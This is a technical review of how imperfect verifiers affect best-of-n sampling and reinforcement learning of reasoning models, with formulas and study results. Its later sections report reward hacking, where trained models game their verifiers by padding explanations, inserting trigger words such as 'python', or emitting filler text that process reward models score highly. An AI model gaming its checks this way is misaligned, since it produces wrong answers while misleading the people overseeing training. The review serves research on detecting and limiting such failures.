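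This is strong evidence that a group of mediocre judges can outperform each of its members, but only for questions with short answers. The calculation assumes that verifiers make mistakes independently, whereas real ones tend to fail on the same hard questions. For example, NVIDIA's three verifiers all gave a perfect score to a proof that deserved 0. The Weaver paper reports that adding verifiers brings diminishing returns for the same reason.

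### Masullo's draft

On the day of the Lean proof, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo. Torres recounts that readers using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours. Finding these possible errors evidently took much less time than writing the draft.

Vakil's update leaves open whether the problems are fatal, and the number of reports isn't enough to tell. A judge that wrongly faulted one page in a hundred would report about nine problems in a flawless 940-page draft, so mathematicians still have to examine each report. If the models had found nothing, the draft would still have been unverified, because a judge that accepts even a small share of wrong steps can easily miss the one that matters.

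## What happens to accuracy as more candidates are sampled

The more candidates a system samples, the more likely it is to find one that its verifier accepts. But on any one problem, an accepted candidate is no more likely to be right after a thousand attempts than after one. Across a mix of easy and hard problems, the accuracy of accepted answers tends to fall as sampling continues. If a system instead returns the highest-scoring candidate, its accuracy can rise, level off or start to fall.

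### The accuracy of an accepted answer

Suppose a system draws candidates one at a time and returns the first one that the verifier accepts. As before, p is the probability that a candidate is right, τ the true acceptance rate and f the false acceptance rate. On each draw the verifier accepts a right candidate with probability τp and a wrong one with probability f(1 − p). Write s for the sum of these, the chance that it accepts at all. The system returns a right answer on draw k if the verifier rejects the first k − 1 candidates and then accepts a right one, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1) τp. Adding these up over n draws gives the probability of success:

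$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p+f(1-p)}\bigl(1-(1-s)^n\bigr).$$

The bracket is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one of n candidates, and it approaches 1 as n grows. The fraction is the precision defined earlier, which is the probability that an accepted answer is correct, and it doesn't depend on n. Iyengar proves that the formula also holds if the system draws all n candidates and picks at random among the accepted ones.

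The table shows how often the system returns a correct answer when its verifier accepts 95% of correct candidates and 1% of incorrect ones.

| Candidates that are right | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | Accuracy of an accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 9% | 42% | 49% | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 6% | 9% | 9% |

Acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is right by τ/f, which is 95 here. Odds of 1 to 99 become roughly even, but on a harder problem, odds of 1 to 999 improve only to about 1 to 10.5. For 90% of accepted answers to the harder problem to be right, the verifier could accept at most about one in every 9,500 wrong candidates.

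Small trials can hide this limit. Iyengar shows that false acceptances lower the success rate by at most nf, compared with a verifier that has the same τ but never accepts a wrong candidate. With f at 1% and five attempts, the loss is at most five percentage points. A developer who tests a verifier with five attempts per problem could easily conclude that it will also work well with five thousand.

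### Hard problems take longest to pass

Accuracy does depend on the number of candidates when the problems differ in difficulty. For example, a set of 1,000 problems might contain 500 where each candidate has a 50% chance of being right and 500 where the chance is 0.1%. The system uses the same verifier as before and returns nothing if the verifier rejects every candidate.

| Attempts per problem | Right answers returned | Wrong answers returned | Share right |
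|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 238 | 7 | 97% |
| 10 | 499 | 53 | 90% |
| 100 | 524 | 310 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 538 | 462 | 54% |

The verifier accepts a candidate for nearly every easy problem within ten attempts. Almost all the answers it accepts after that are to hard problems, where 91% of accepted candidates are wrong. Increasing the number of attempts from 10 to 1,000 adds about 40 right answers and 410 wrong ones.

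Whether the extra attempts are worth making depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer has a value of 1 and a wrong one has a value of −c, accepting an answer is worthwhile only if its chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). When a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 80%.

Stroebl and colleagues measured this effect in 2024 on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. Their system returned the first program to pass HumanEval's original tests, and they then checked it with the much larger test suite of HumanEval+. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in the main comparison, even though computation carried no penalty. The optimum was often below ten at other penalties too, and it was zero when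 the penalty was high enough. For Code Llama, the share of wrong programs rose only gradually with more attempts, so the optimum was much higher when the penalty was low.

In this experiment, a larger share of the weaker models' accepted programs were wrong. That limits how far a developer can replace a strong model with many attempts by a cheap one. If a strong model is right 90% of the time on a single attempt, and only 85% of a weak model's accepted programs are right, no amount of sampling will let the weak model match the strong one. Several of the models that Stroebl and colleagues tested could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy for this reason. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would have narrowed the gap.

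In October 2026 Iyengar reported a result that seems to contradict that of Stroebl and colleagues, but the two are compatible because they measure different things. Iyengar measured f, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, and found that on HumanEval it was higher for stronger models, ranging from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues looked at the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which also depends on how often the model is right. If the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests pass every right program, these values of f mean that 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are right, compared with 97% of the strong model's. The strong model does better here because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though the tests catch a smaller share of them.

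A developer who upgrades the generator therefore has to measure f again. If the verifier gives scores, adjusting the threshold may be enough, but a test suite has no threshold. Iyengar found that, at a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from the larger of two Llama models than from the smaller one. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed.

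### Repeated checks and shared blind spots

Requiring a candidate to pass several checks, as DeepSeek and NVIDIA did, lowers f, the fraction of wrong candidates accepted. If three checks each independently accept 95% of correct candidates and 1% of wrong ones, together they accept 86% of correct candidates and one in a million wrong ones. On a problem where one candidate in a thousand is correct, the accuracy of an accepted answer rises from 9% with one check to 99.9% with all three.

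But some wrong candidates may fool every check. Let g be the share of wrong candidates that do, and h the chance that a single check accepts any other wrong candidate. Then k checks accept a wrong candidate with probability

$$g+(1-g)h^k,$$

which never falls below g. Suppose one wrong candidate in 500 fools every check, and h is 0.8%, so that a single check still accepts about 1% of wrong candidates. On the same problem, two checks raise accuracy from 9% to 30%. A third check doesn't improve it, and with ten checks it falls to 23%. By then nearly all the false acceptances come from the blind spot, which more checks can't reduce, while every check still rejects another 5% of right candidates. Drawing more candidates makes up for the false rejections, but it also gives the system more chances to draw something in the blind spot.

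Taking a majority vote among the checks rejects fewer right candidates but can make the blind spot larger. In Iyengar's example, 60% of wrong answers are each accepted in 75% of the judges' verdicts, and the rest are each accepted in 5%. A single verdict accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a majority of a very large number of verdicts accepts 60%. Suppose also that the judges always accept 90% of right answers and always reject the other 10%, and that 40% of all candidates are right. Voting then lowers the accuracy of an accepted answer from 56% to 50%.

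In general, voting lowers that accuracy if it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. Iyengar tested this condition on published verdicts from eight language-model judges, comparing one verdict from a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine verdicts. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, voting multiplied the acceptance of wrong answers by 1.05 and of right answers by 1.03. The judges often made the same mistake, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. The success rate changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points.

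Unlike on the previous set of questions, consulting the same panel of judges repeatedly was worthwhile on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Voting multiplied the acceptance of wrong answers by 0.75 and of right answers by 1.07. Success rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidates per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

Average error rates poorly predicted the gain on GPQA. A version of Iyengar's model that used one average τ and one distribution of f for all questions predicted a gain of 10 points with 64 candidates, twice the actual gain. The judges' error rates varied with the difficulty of the question, and averaging hid this. A single published error rate for a verifier also hides such variation.

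### Choosing the highest score

In best-of-n sampling, a candidate can get the highest score because it is good, because the verifier overrates it, or both. Sampling more candidates tends to raise the top score and the amount by which the verifier overrates the candidate that receives it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through a simple case. Let the score be the true quality X plus an independent error Z with a mean of zero, both normally distributed. If a candidate's score is x, its expected quality is

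$$\mathbb{E}[X]+\bigl(x-\mathbb{E}[X]\bigr)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If quality and error vary equally, a candidate that scores 4 points above average has an expected quality only 2 points above average. A higher score still means a better candidate on average, so sampling more candidates never does harm. Accuracy can fall only if the errors follow some other pattern, such as being larger on bad candidates than on good ones.

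Early experiments showed that accuracy could level off or decline as more candidates were sampled. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at about 400 solutions per problem, and suspected that larger searches turned up wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

Brown and colleagues sampled much further in 2024, drawing 10,000 solutions from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 128 competition problems. Between 100 and 10,000 solutions, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples) rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried three ways of choosing an answer: a majority vote, the top score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by the scores. Even with 10,000 solutions, these methods chose a correct answer for fewer than half the problems. The largest improvement in accuracy over that range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

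Majority voting was bound to level off, because a right answer that appears once in a thousand attempts can't win the vote. A reward model could in principle pick out such an answer. To check whether right answers came with sound reasoning that a reward model could recognise, Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions to school arithmetic problems that had reached the right answer. Over 90% had sound reasoning, even on problems that the generator rarely solved, so the weakness was in the reward model, at least on these easier problems. On contest problems stated in Lean, selection was not an obstacle, so every gain in coverage was a gain in problems solved.

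### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao and colleagues measured the decline more systematically. They expressed the strength of selection as a divergence, which measures how far best-of-n sampling moves the output away from what the generator would normally produce. Give each possible output a rank u between 0, for the lowest score, and 1, for the highest. Best-of-n multiplies the probability density at rank u by n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the outputs that the system selects:

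$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\bigl(n u^{n-1}\bigr)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With natural logarithms, this is 1.4 for 10 candidates, 3.6 for 100, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Each tenfold increase in candidates adds only about 2.3, so selection strengthens slowly.

Collecting enough human judgements would have been very expensive, so a large reward model stood in for people. Its scores counted as the truth, and Gao and colleagues called it the gold model. It labelled pairs of answers to general instructions, and they trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on these labels. They then picked the best of n answers by the proxy's score and looked up the gold score of each winner. If d is the square root of the divergence, the average gain in gold score followed the curve

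$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d).$$

The constant α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form using data with up to 1,000 candidates, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain is 1.18 at 100 candidates, peaks at 1.25 near 1,400, and falls to 1.16 at 60,000, slightly below its value at 100. In the experiments, the peak was higher with larger proxies and with proxies trained on more data. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence.

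The gold score rates answers to general instructions, which can be partly right in a way that a proof or a program can't. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a decline happens than evidence of where it would begin in mathematics.

Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. Suppose the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the reward model learns from M comparisons. The comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others. Even perfect use of them can do no better than pick the best of those answers that are relevant to the prompt. If q is the chance that an answer is relevant and K is the divergence, the gain is at most

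$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2qM)\}}.$$

Accuracy is limited by how strongly the system selects when K is small and by the amount of data when K is large, at which point further sampling only adds risk. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in step with log(qM). Since K is about log n − 1, n should grow at most roughly in proportion to qM, the number of relevant comparisons.

The test of the rule used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies trained on M = 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold score rose roughly linearly with √(log M), which explained 99.2% of the variation. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain for that proxy. Fits proportional to M or √M were much worse. The peak score therefore rises slowly with more data, since raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √(log M) by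 only 40%.

### When wrong answers take the top score

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (October 2026), Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada gave an account of how accuracy changes with the number of candidates when each answer is either right or wrong. If each candidate has probability p of being right, about np of n candidates are right and n(1 − p) are wrong. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest score among the right ones beats the highest score among the wrong ones. As n grows, success depends less on the two groups' typical scores and more on how often each group produces very high scores (its upper tail).

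| Does a right answer usually outscore a wrong one? | Group whose top scores eventually win | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Right answers | Rises steadily |
| No | Right answers | Falls at first, then rises |
| Yes | Wrong answers | Rises at first, then falls |
| No | Wrong answers | Falls steadily |

The third row matches the curve that Cobbe and colleagues found. This pattern is also dangerous in practice, because a trial with few candidates shows only the rise in accuracy and not the later fall.

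If the scores in each group are normally distributed, the highest of n scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n), where μ is the group's mean and σ its standard deviation. The group with the larger σ always wins eventually, however low its mean. Using c for right answers and w for wrong ones, and ignoring the difference in the groups' sizes, the two highest scores are level when

$$\log n^\star=\frac12\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2.$$

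Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average. The crossover comes at about 3,000 candidates if the standard deviation of scores is 0.25 larger for wrong answers than for right ones, and at about 23 if it is 0.4 larger. So a modest change in the spread of wrong answers' scores can determine whether sampling a thousand candidates helps or hurts. The formula gives only the approximate scale of the crossover, not the exact best n.

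Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and generator, from data that Brown and colleagues had released. In 71% of cases, right answers had a higher mean score than wrong answers, but wrong answers' scores had a larger variance. If scores were exactly normally distributed, accuracy would eventually fall in all of these cases as more candidates were sampled, but the fall may not begin until the number of samples is far larger than is practical.

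An average over many problems can also hide the decline. With one of the reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, overall accuracy rose from 33.5% with 32 candidates to 39.5% with 8,192, but accuracy on the cases that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. In some of these cases, the system no longer selected right answers that it had selected with fewer candidates, while gains on other problems raised the average.

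Even when an imperfect score reliably selects a right answer given enough candidates, accuracy improves more slowly than with a perfect verifier. A perfect verifier makes the chance of failure shrink exponentially as the number of candidates, n, grows, but Yano and colleagues found that with normally distributed scores it shrinks only about as fast as a power of n.

Iyengar reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any particular distribution. As n grows, the accuracy of top-score selection approaches the share of correct answers among the highest-scoring candidates. That share can be higher or lower than the share among all candidates above a threshold. For example, picking the candidate scored highest by Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers, gave 86–93% accuracy on MATH-500, against about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA it gave about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single judge's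 verdict.

### Limiting the damage

The simplest way to save compute with a yes-or-no verifier is to stop at the first accepted candidate, since further candidates can't make the answer more accurate. In Iyengar's simulations on programming contest problems, this matched the success rate of a fixed plan while using 5–25% less of the budget. Using the saved budget on unsolved problems raised the success rate by another 0.56 points on average. The tests in these simulations rarely accepted wrong programs. With a more lenient verifier, the extra attempts would go to the hard problems, where accepted answers are least reliable.

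The best threshold for a scored verifier also changes with the number of attempts. Iyengar studied an agent that repairs real software, with a language model scoring its patches. With one attempt per issue, rejecting every patch that scored below 0.5 cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the system discarded correct patches and had nothing else to submit. It was better to accept any patch with one attempt, use a lenient threshold with two, and use a stricter one with four or more. With two or more attempts, submitting the top-scoring patch did better than using any threshold. A wrong patch counts as no worse than no patch in these figures, so someone who would be harmed by a wrong patch might still prefer to reject low-scoring ones.

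Cobbe and colleagues let several of the highest-ranked solutions vote on the final answer, so that one overrated solution couldn't decide it alone. With 100 solutions, it was best to let the top three to five vote, and with 3,200, about the top 30. Voting works for problems with a short answer, but two proofs seldom match closely enough to count as votes for the same thing.

Yano and colleagues used their crossover formula to decide when to stop sampling. After at least 32 candidates, the system fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the right answers. It stops if the other curve is wider and the number of candidates has passed the estimated crossover. The rule needs no labels. With the Skywork model and a budget of 8,192 candidates, it reduced sampling by 28% and left overall accuracy almost unchanged, at 39.4% compared with 39.5% without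 the rule. In the reward-hacking cases, it raised accuracy from 4.9% to 8.6%. Accuracy in those cases was 15.7% at 32 candidates, so the rule often stopped too late.

A small set of problems with known answers allows more precise planning. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, draws a few dozen candidates for each of these problems, estimates p, τ and f along with how they vary together, and predicts how well each possible plan would do. It then selects which generator to use, how many candidates to draw and how much checking to do. The table shows how many percentage points each choice fell short of the best plan in hindsight on new problems.

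| Problems and verifier | Loss with SPLIT | Fixed rule for comparison | Loss with fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, simulated verifier | 0.54 | Always use the strongest generator | 12.35 |
| MATH-500, language-model judges | 0.06 | Always take nine verdicts | 1.69 |
| GPQA, language-model judges | 0.02 | Always take one verdict | 2.58 |
| Software repair, scored patches | 0.33 | Always use a threshold of 0.5 | 2.62 |

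The large loss in the first row came from budgets too small for even one attempt by the strongest model. The software figure is for the better of two versions of SPLIT. When the method selected the version automatically, the loss was 0.56 points.

SPLIT also found that a second generator helps less than people often assume. Mixing attempts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on MATH problems added only 1.6 points, because the two models mostly fail on the same problems. If they failed independently, the gain should have been about 5 points.

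The plan is reliable only if the trial problems and generators resemble the ones in use. Iyengar's forecasts, based on a few older software agents, badly underestimated what newer agents could do. The method also assumes that candidates for the same problem are independent, so near-duplicates could skew its results. Labeling is the obstacle for proofs in ordinary language, because experts would have to grade dozens of attempts at each trial problem before planning could begin.

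## What happens when a model is trained against its verifier

Best-of-n sampling leaves the generator unchanged, so an error it makes once in a thousand candidates stays that rare. In reinforcement learning, each wrong answer that the verifier accepts makes similar answers more likely in the next round. An error too rare to show up when a developer tests the verifier can therefore become the generator's usual output.

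### One update, then ten

Most of the studies in this section use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The generator writes a group of answers to one problem, the verifier gives each answer a reward, and the system calculates an advantage for each answer i:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here rᵢ is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

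Suppose a group of eight answers contains two correct answers, five errors that the verifier rejects, and one error that it accepts. With a reward of 1 for each accepted answer and 0 for each rejected one, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Each rejected error has an advantage of −0.77. Both correct answers and the accepted error have an advantage of 1.29, so the update promotes the accepted error as strongly as it promotes each correct answer.

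The effect of many updates depends on how easily the model learns each kind of answer, and a shortcut is often easier to learn than a method. Suppose that at first 20% of answers are correct, 1% are errors the verifier accepts, and 79% are errors it rejects. Each round of training doubles the weight of correct answers and triples the weight of accepted errors, both relative to rejected errors.

| Round | Correct | Accepted errors | Ordinary errors | Total accepted |
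|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 79% | 21% |
| 2 | 48% | 5% | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% | 16% | 84% |
| 6 | 61% | 35% | 4% | 96% |
| 8 | 44% | 56% | 1% | 99% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The acceptance rate rises in every round, while correctness peaks at about two-thirds and then falls. This is verifier hacking, which most papers call reward hacking. A developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well.

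If correct answers and accepted errors grew at the same rate, accepted errors would level off at about 5% of all answers. But on a hard problem where the generator starts with 0.1% correct answers and 1% accepted errors, equal growth would bring accepted errors to about 91% of all answers.

### When acceptance rises and correctness falls

In September 2026, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when training has this effect. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer. If p is the share of answers it accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, then correctness is p(1 − q). While acceptance is rising, correctness falls whenever

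$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt}>(1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}.$$

The right side is the gain in correct answers from a higher acceptance rate, and the left side is the loss from a larger share of accepted answers being wrong. Between rounds 5 and 6 in the example above, the gain is about 3 percentage points and the loss is about 8.

Two things determine whether q grows. First, accepted errors influence each update in proportion to their share, so training promotes them more strongly as they become more common. Second, updates that favor correct answers over rejected ones may also make accepted errors more or less likely. In a toy generator with a separate parameter for each of the three kinds of answer, these effects together make q grow only if it is already above one half. A language model uses the same parameters for every kind of answer, so learning the layout of a correct solution can also make accepted errors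 more likely, and q can grow from a much lower starting point. In one simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness rose throughout training when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell throughout when 50% were wrong.

A further proof shows that the training record alone can't reveal accepted errors. Suppose a developer logs every prompt, answer, reward and gradient. These all depend on the verifier's verdicts, not on whether an accepted answer is correct, so the log would look the same if every accepted answer were right. An alarm that uses only the log would therefore go off equally often whether or not the verifier had accepted errors. More verdicts from the same verifier don't help, so somebody has to check some of the answers in another way.

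To test this on a language model, the researchers had a half-billion-parameter model replace a string of digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a wrong answer that ended in the correct two digits. After 20 rounds, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had designed the task to be hackable and had first trained the model on a mixture in which 30% of the examples were wrong answers that the verifier accepted. The result therefore shows how far the process can go, but not how often it happens in practice.

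### A study with an exact reward

Researchers can rarely measure the true quality of every answer during training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, November 2026) does so by using a narrow task. A set of rules allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features determine each decision. The model has to explain a decision by citing those features, and its true score is high if it cites them and no others.

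The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against the exact score and against seven kinds of degraded verifier. The true score on new sets of rules started at 0.731. Where the table gives two scores, they come from separate runs.

| Verifier used in training | How it differs from the exact score | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | no difference | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | checks only that the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
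| Recall only | gives credit for relevant features, with no penalty for others | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Noisy, 5% | misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Noisy, 15% | misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noisy, 30% | misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Coarse | can't tell some related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
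| Out of date | lacks one of the rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | uses a model to identify the cited features | 0.865 |

The sufficiency verifier has an obvious loophole, since citing all ten features is always enough. The model learned to pad its explanations, and one explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three determined the decision. In the first of the two runs, the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

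The outcome-only verifier failed because it stopped providing a training signal. The model nearly always made the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps every answer in a group earned the same reward and every advantage was zero. A sound proof checker has a similar limitation, because the generator gets no training signal when every attempt in a group fails.

The out-of-date verifier gave scores that were much too low but did no measurable harm. GRPO compares answers within a group, so the verifier's ranking of them matters most. Arunkumar and colleagues measured misranking as the chance that a verifier scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. It was 50% for the outcome-only verifier, 21% for the sufficiency verifier and, in a separate test on the training rules, 9% for the language-model judge. For the same amount of misranking, verifiers that overrated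 explanations did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them (plausible range 1.7 to 7.3).

The judge's good result comes from a single run, and the judge only had to identify which features an explanation cited, which is much easier than judging a proof. The team repeated the sufficiency experiment in ten further runs with different software and a range of settings. The true score ended below that of the exact-reward run every time, by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment. None of the possible causes the team tested accounted for the smaller gap. No model had more than 4 billion parameters.

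### Random errors and systematic errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) concluded in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that a fairly unreliable verifier is adequate for training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python tasks and deliberately corrupted the test results, reversing every result for a whole group of answers with probability p. Final scores were within 1 percentage point of normal training for the tested values of p up to 20%, but the measurements are uncertain enough that the true loss at 20% could be nearly 3 points. Scores were about 2 points lower than normal at 30% and substantially lower at 40%.

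The mathematics explains why this noise does so little harm. Reversing every reward in a group reverses every advantage, so the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A+p(-A)=(1-2p)A.$$

At p = 20%, the average update still points in the right direction, with 60% of its normal strength. Reversing the results for individual answers, which scrambles the rankings within a group, seemed to do more harm. At a rate of 10%, it lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, though this comparison used only a few runs.

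In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) argue that such experiments miss the main danger because they use random verifier errors. A generator can learn to cause systematic errors, which depend on what the answer looks like, but not random ones. The team trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums of decimal numbers and gave the verifier specific faults. Random errors slowed learning but barely changed the final result.

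Systematic false rejections also only delayed learning. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so almost no answers earned a reward at first. One model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

Systematic false acceptances did lasting damage, but the amount depended on what the verifier wrongly accepted. One verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin its answers with that word and mostly continued to reason correctly, but it stopped improving because nearly everything it wrote earned the reward. Another verifier accepted any answer containing "python". The model learned to write what looked like Python code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. The second fault did more damage because the model learned to use "python" with a way of answering that usually gave the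 wrong result.

A low initial error rate in the verifier didn't guarantee a good outcome. One verifier accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low, and the model's performance levelled off below its normal level. Another version accepted errors in only one direction. It accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the model performed worse, probably because it learned to overshoot or undershoot consistently.

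The two studies are compatible. Egashira and colleagues cite a theoretical result that random errors only slow learning as long as the true acceptance rate τ is higher than the false acceptance rate f. That result treats both rates as fixed, but with systematic errors, f changes because the generator changes. When the verifier accepted nearby answers, f rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their controlled experiments don't model persistent blind spots, but they also trained against real language-model judges. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the reward kept rising while the true score fell from a peak of 0.704 to 0.652. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.871, not far below the 0.900 from running the tests.

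Learned verifiers make systematic errors, so the experiments with planted faults are the better guide to what happens when a model is trained against one, although they tested only arithmetic. Noise percentages are also hard to compare between studies. Noise of 15% did far more damage in the November study than in the Python tasks, but the November study applied it separately to each of ten features, which corrupted about 80% of the explanations.

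### Rare successes in the training data

Wrong answers that the verifier accepts also enter the training data in rejection sampling and similar methods. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had human experts recheck accepted answers to mathematics problems. The experts rejected 28% when the model had needed two attempts to produce both an accepted and a rejected answer, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. The same effect makes accepted answers to hard problems less reliable in sampling. Language models that did the same rechecking rejected far fewer answers, at most 24% in the five-to-eight group.

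Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs consisting of an accepted and a rejected answer to the same problem. Raising the number of attempts per problem from 2 to 16 increased the number of pairs from 5,246 to 16,241, but the average score on five benchmarks fell from 21.7 to 20.7, which suggests the extra pairs were of poor quality. Another method, which makes at most three attempts per problem, produced 6,197 pairs and a score of 22.2. If the first two attempts fail, the model sees the correct answer and repairs one of its failed solutions. The method then checks whether the repaired reasoning leads to that answer when the answer is withheld. The differences in score are small, but tripling the number of pairs clearly didn't help.

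### Process reward models as training rewards

Process reward models are good at choosing among finished solutions, but generators have easily exploited them in training. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) added up the step scores and combined the total with a reward for the correct answer. More steps meant more reward, so the model learned to add useless ones, some of them a single word or an emoji. It ended up less accurate than a model rewarded only for correct answers.

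Their first remedy was to cap the scores. If the process reward model gives step k a score of sₖ, the step's reward becomes

$$\min(s_k-\eta,\;0).$$

With the threshold η at 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0 and a step that scores 0.2 gets −0.7, so padding a solution with extra steps no longer raises its total reward. The second remedy rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. These differences largely cancel when summed, so the total can't grow without limit as a solution gets longer. Both remedies made training more stable.

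Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, judged a solution by its lowest step score instead of the sum. Training on the sum collapsed at about training step 25, while training on the minimum lasted until about step 270. Using the minimum removes the reward for padding a solution with extra steps. However, a response with no mathematics has no bad step to lower its score, and the model eventually wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing.

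*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on hard contest problems. With a process reward model from the Qwen family, which also used the minimum, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. Every response was the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." With a Skywork process reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. When the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, so a large part of the gain had come from style. The problems were too hard for such a small model, which produced few correct solutions to reward. A stronger generator might have done better.

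Simpler learned verifiers have failed too. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that a small model trained to check mathematics answers worked well for about 450 iterations. After that, the generator learned to fool it with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long strings of meaningless text.

### Adding information from outside the verifier

Mixing in a few reliable rewards helps a good deal. Cheng and colleagues supplied the correct answers to 10% of their problems and used step scores for all of them. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 53.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for step scores alone and 48.3% for correct answers to every problem. But the balance between the two rewards matters. In another run, they doubled the weight of the step scores, and training collapsed within five updates after the answer checker began accepting long,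 repetitive solutions.

*VeriGate* (2026) describes a more cautious mixture that uses step scores only when checking the final answers gives no signal. This keeps the process reward model from overriding the answer check and still gives the generator something to learn from when all its attempts fail.

Egashira and colleagues switched between a faulty verifier and a perfect one during training. Using the perfect verifier for one step in ten was mostly enough to prevent a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it for half the steps. The model usually kept the habit that fooled the faulty verifier and also learned to reason correctly.

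Moya and colleagues instead checked a sample of accepted answers and adjusted each update to make the errors they found less likely, while trying not to slow the rise in acceptance. On the digit task, correctness reached 97.2% when they checked every accepted answer and 95.2% when they checked a quarter of them. These checks were automatic and always right, but checking proofs in ordinary language would require experts or a formal version that a proof checker could read.

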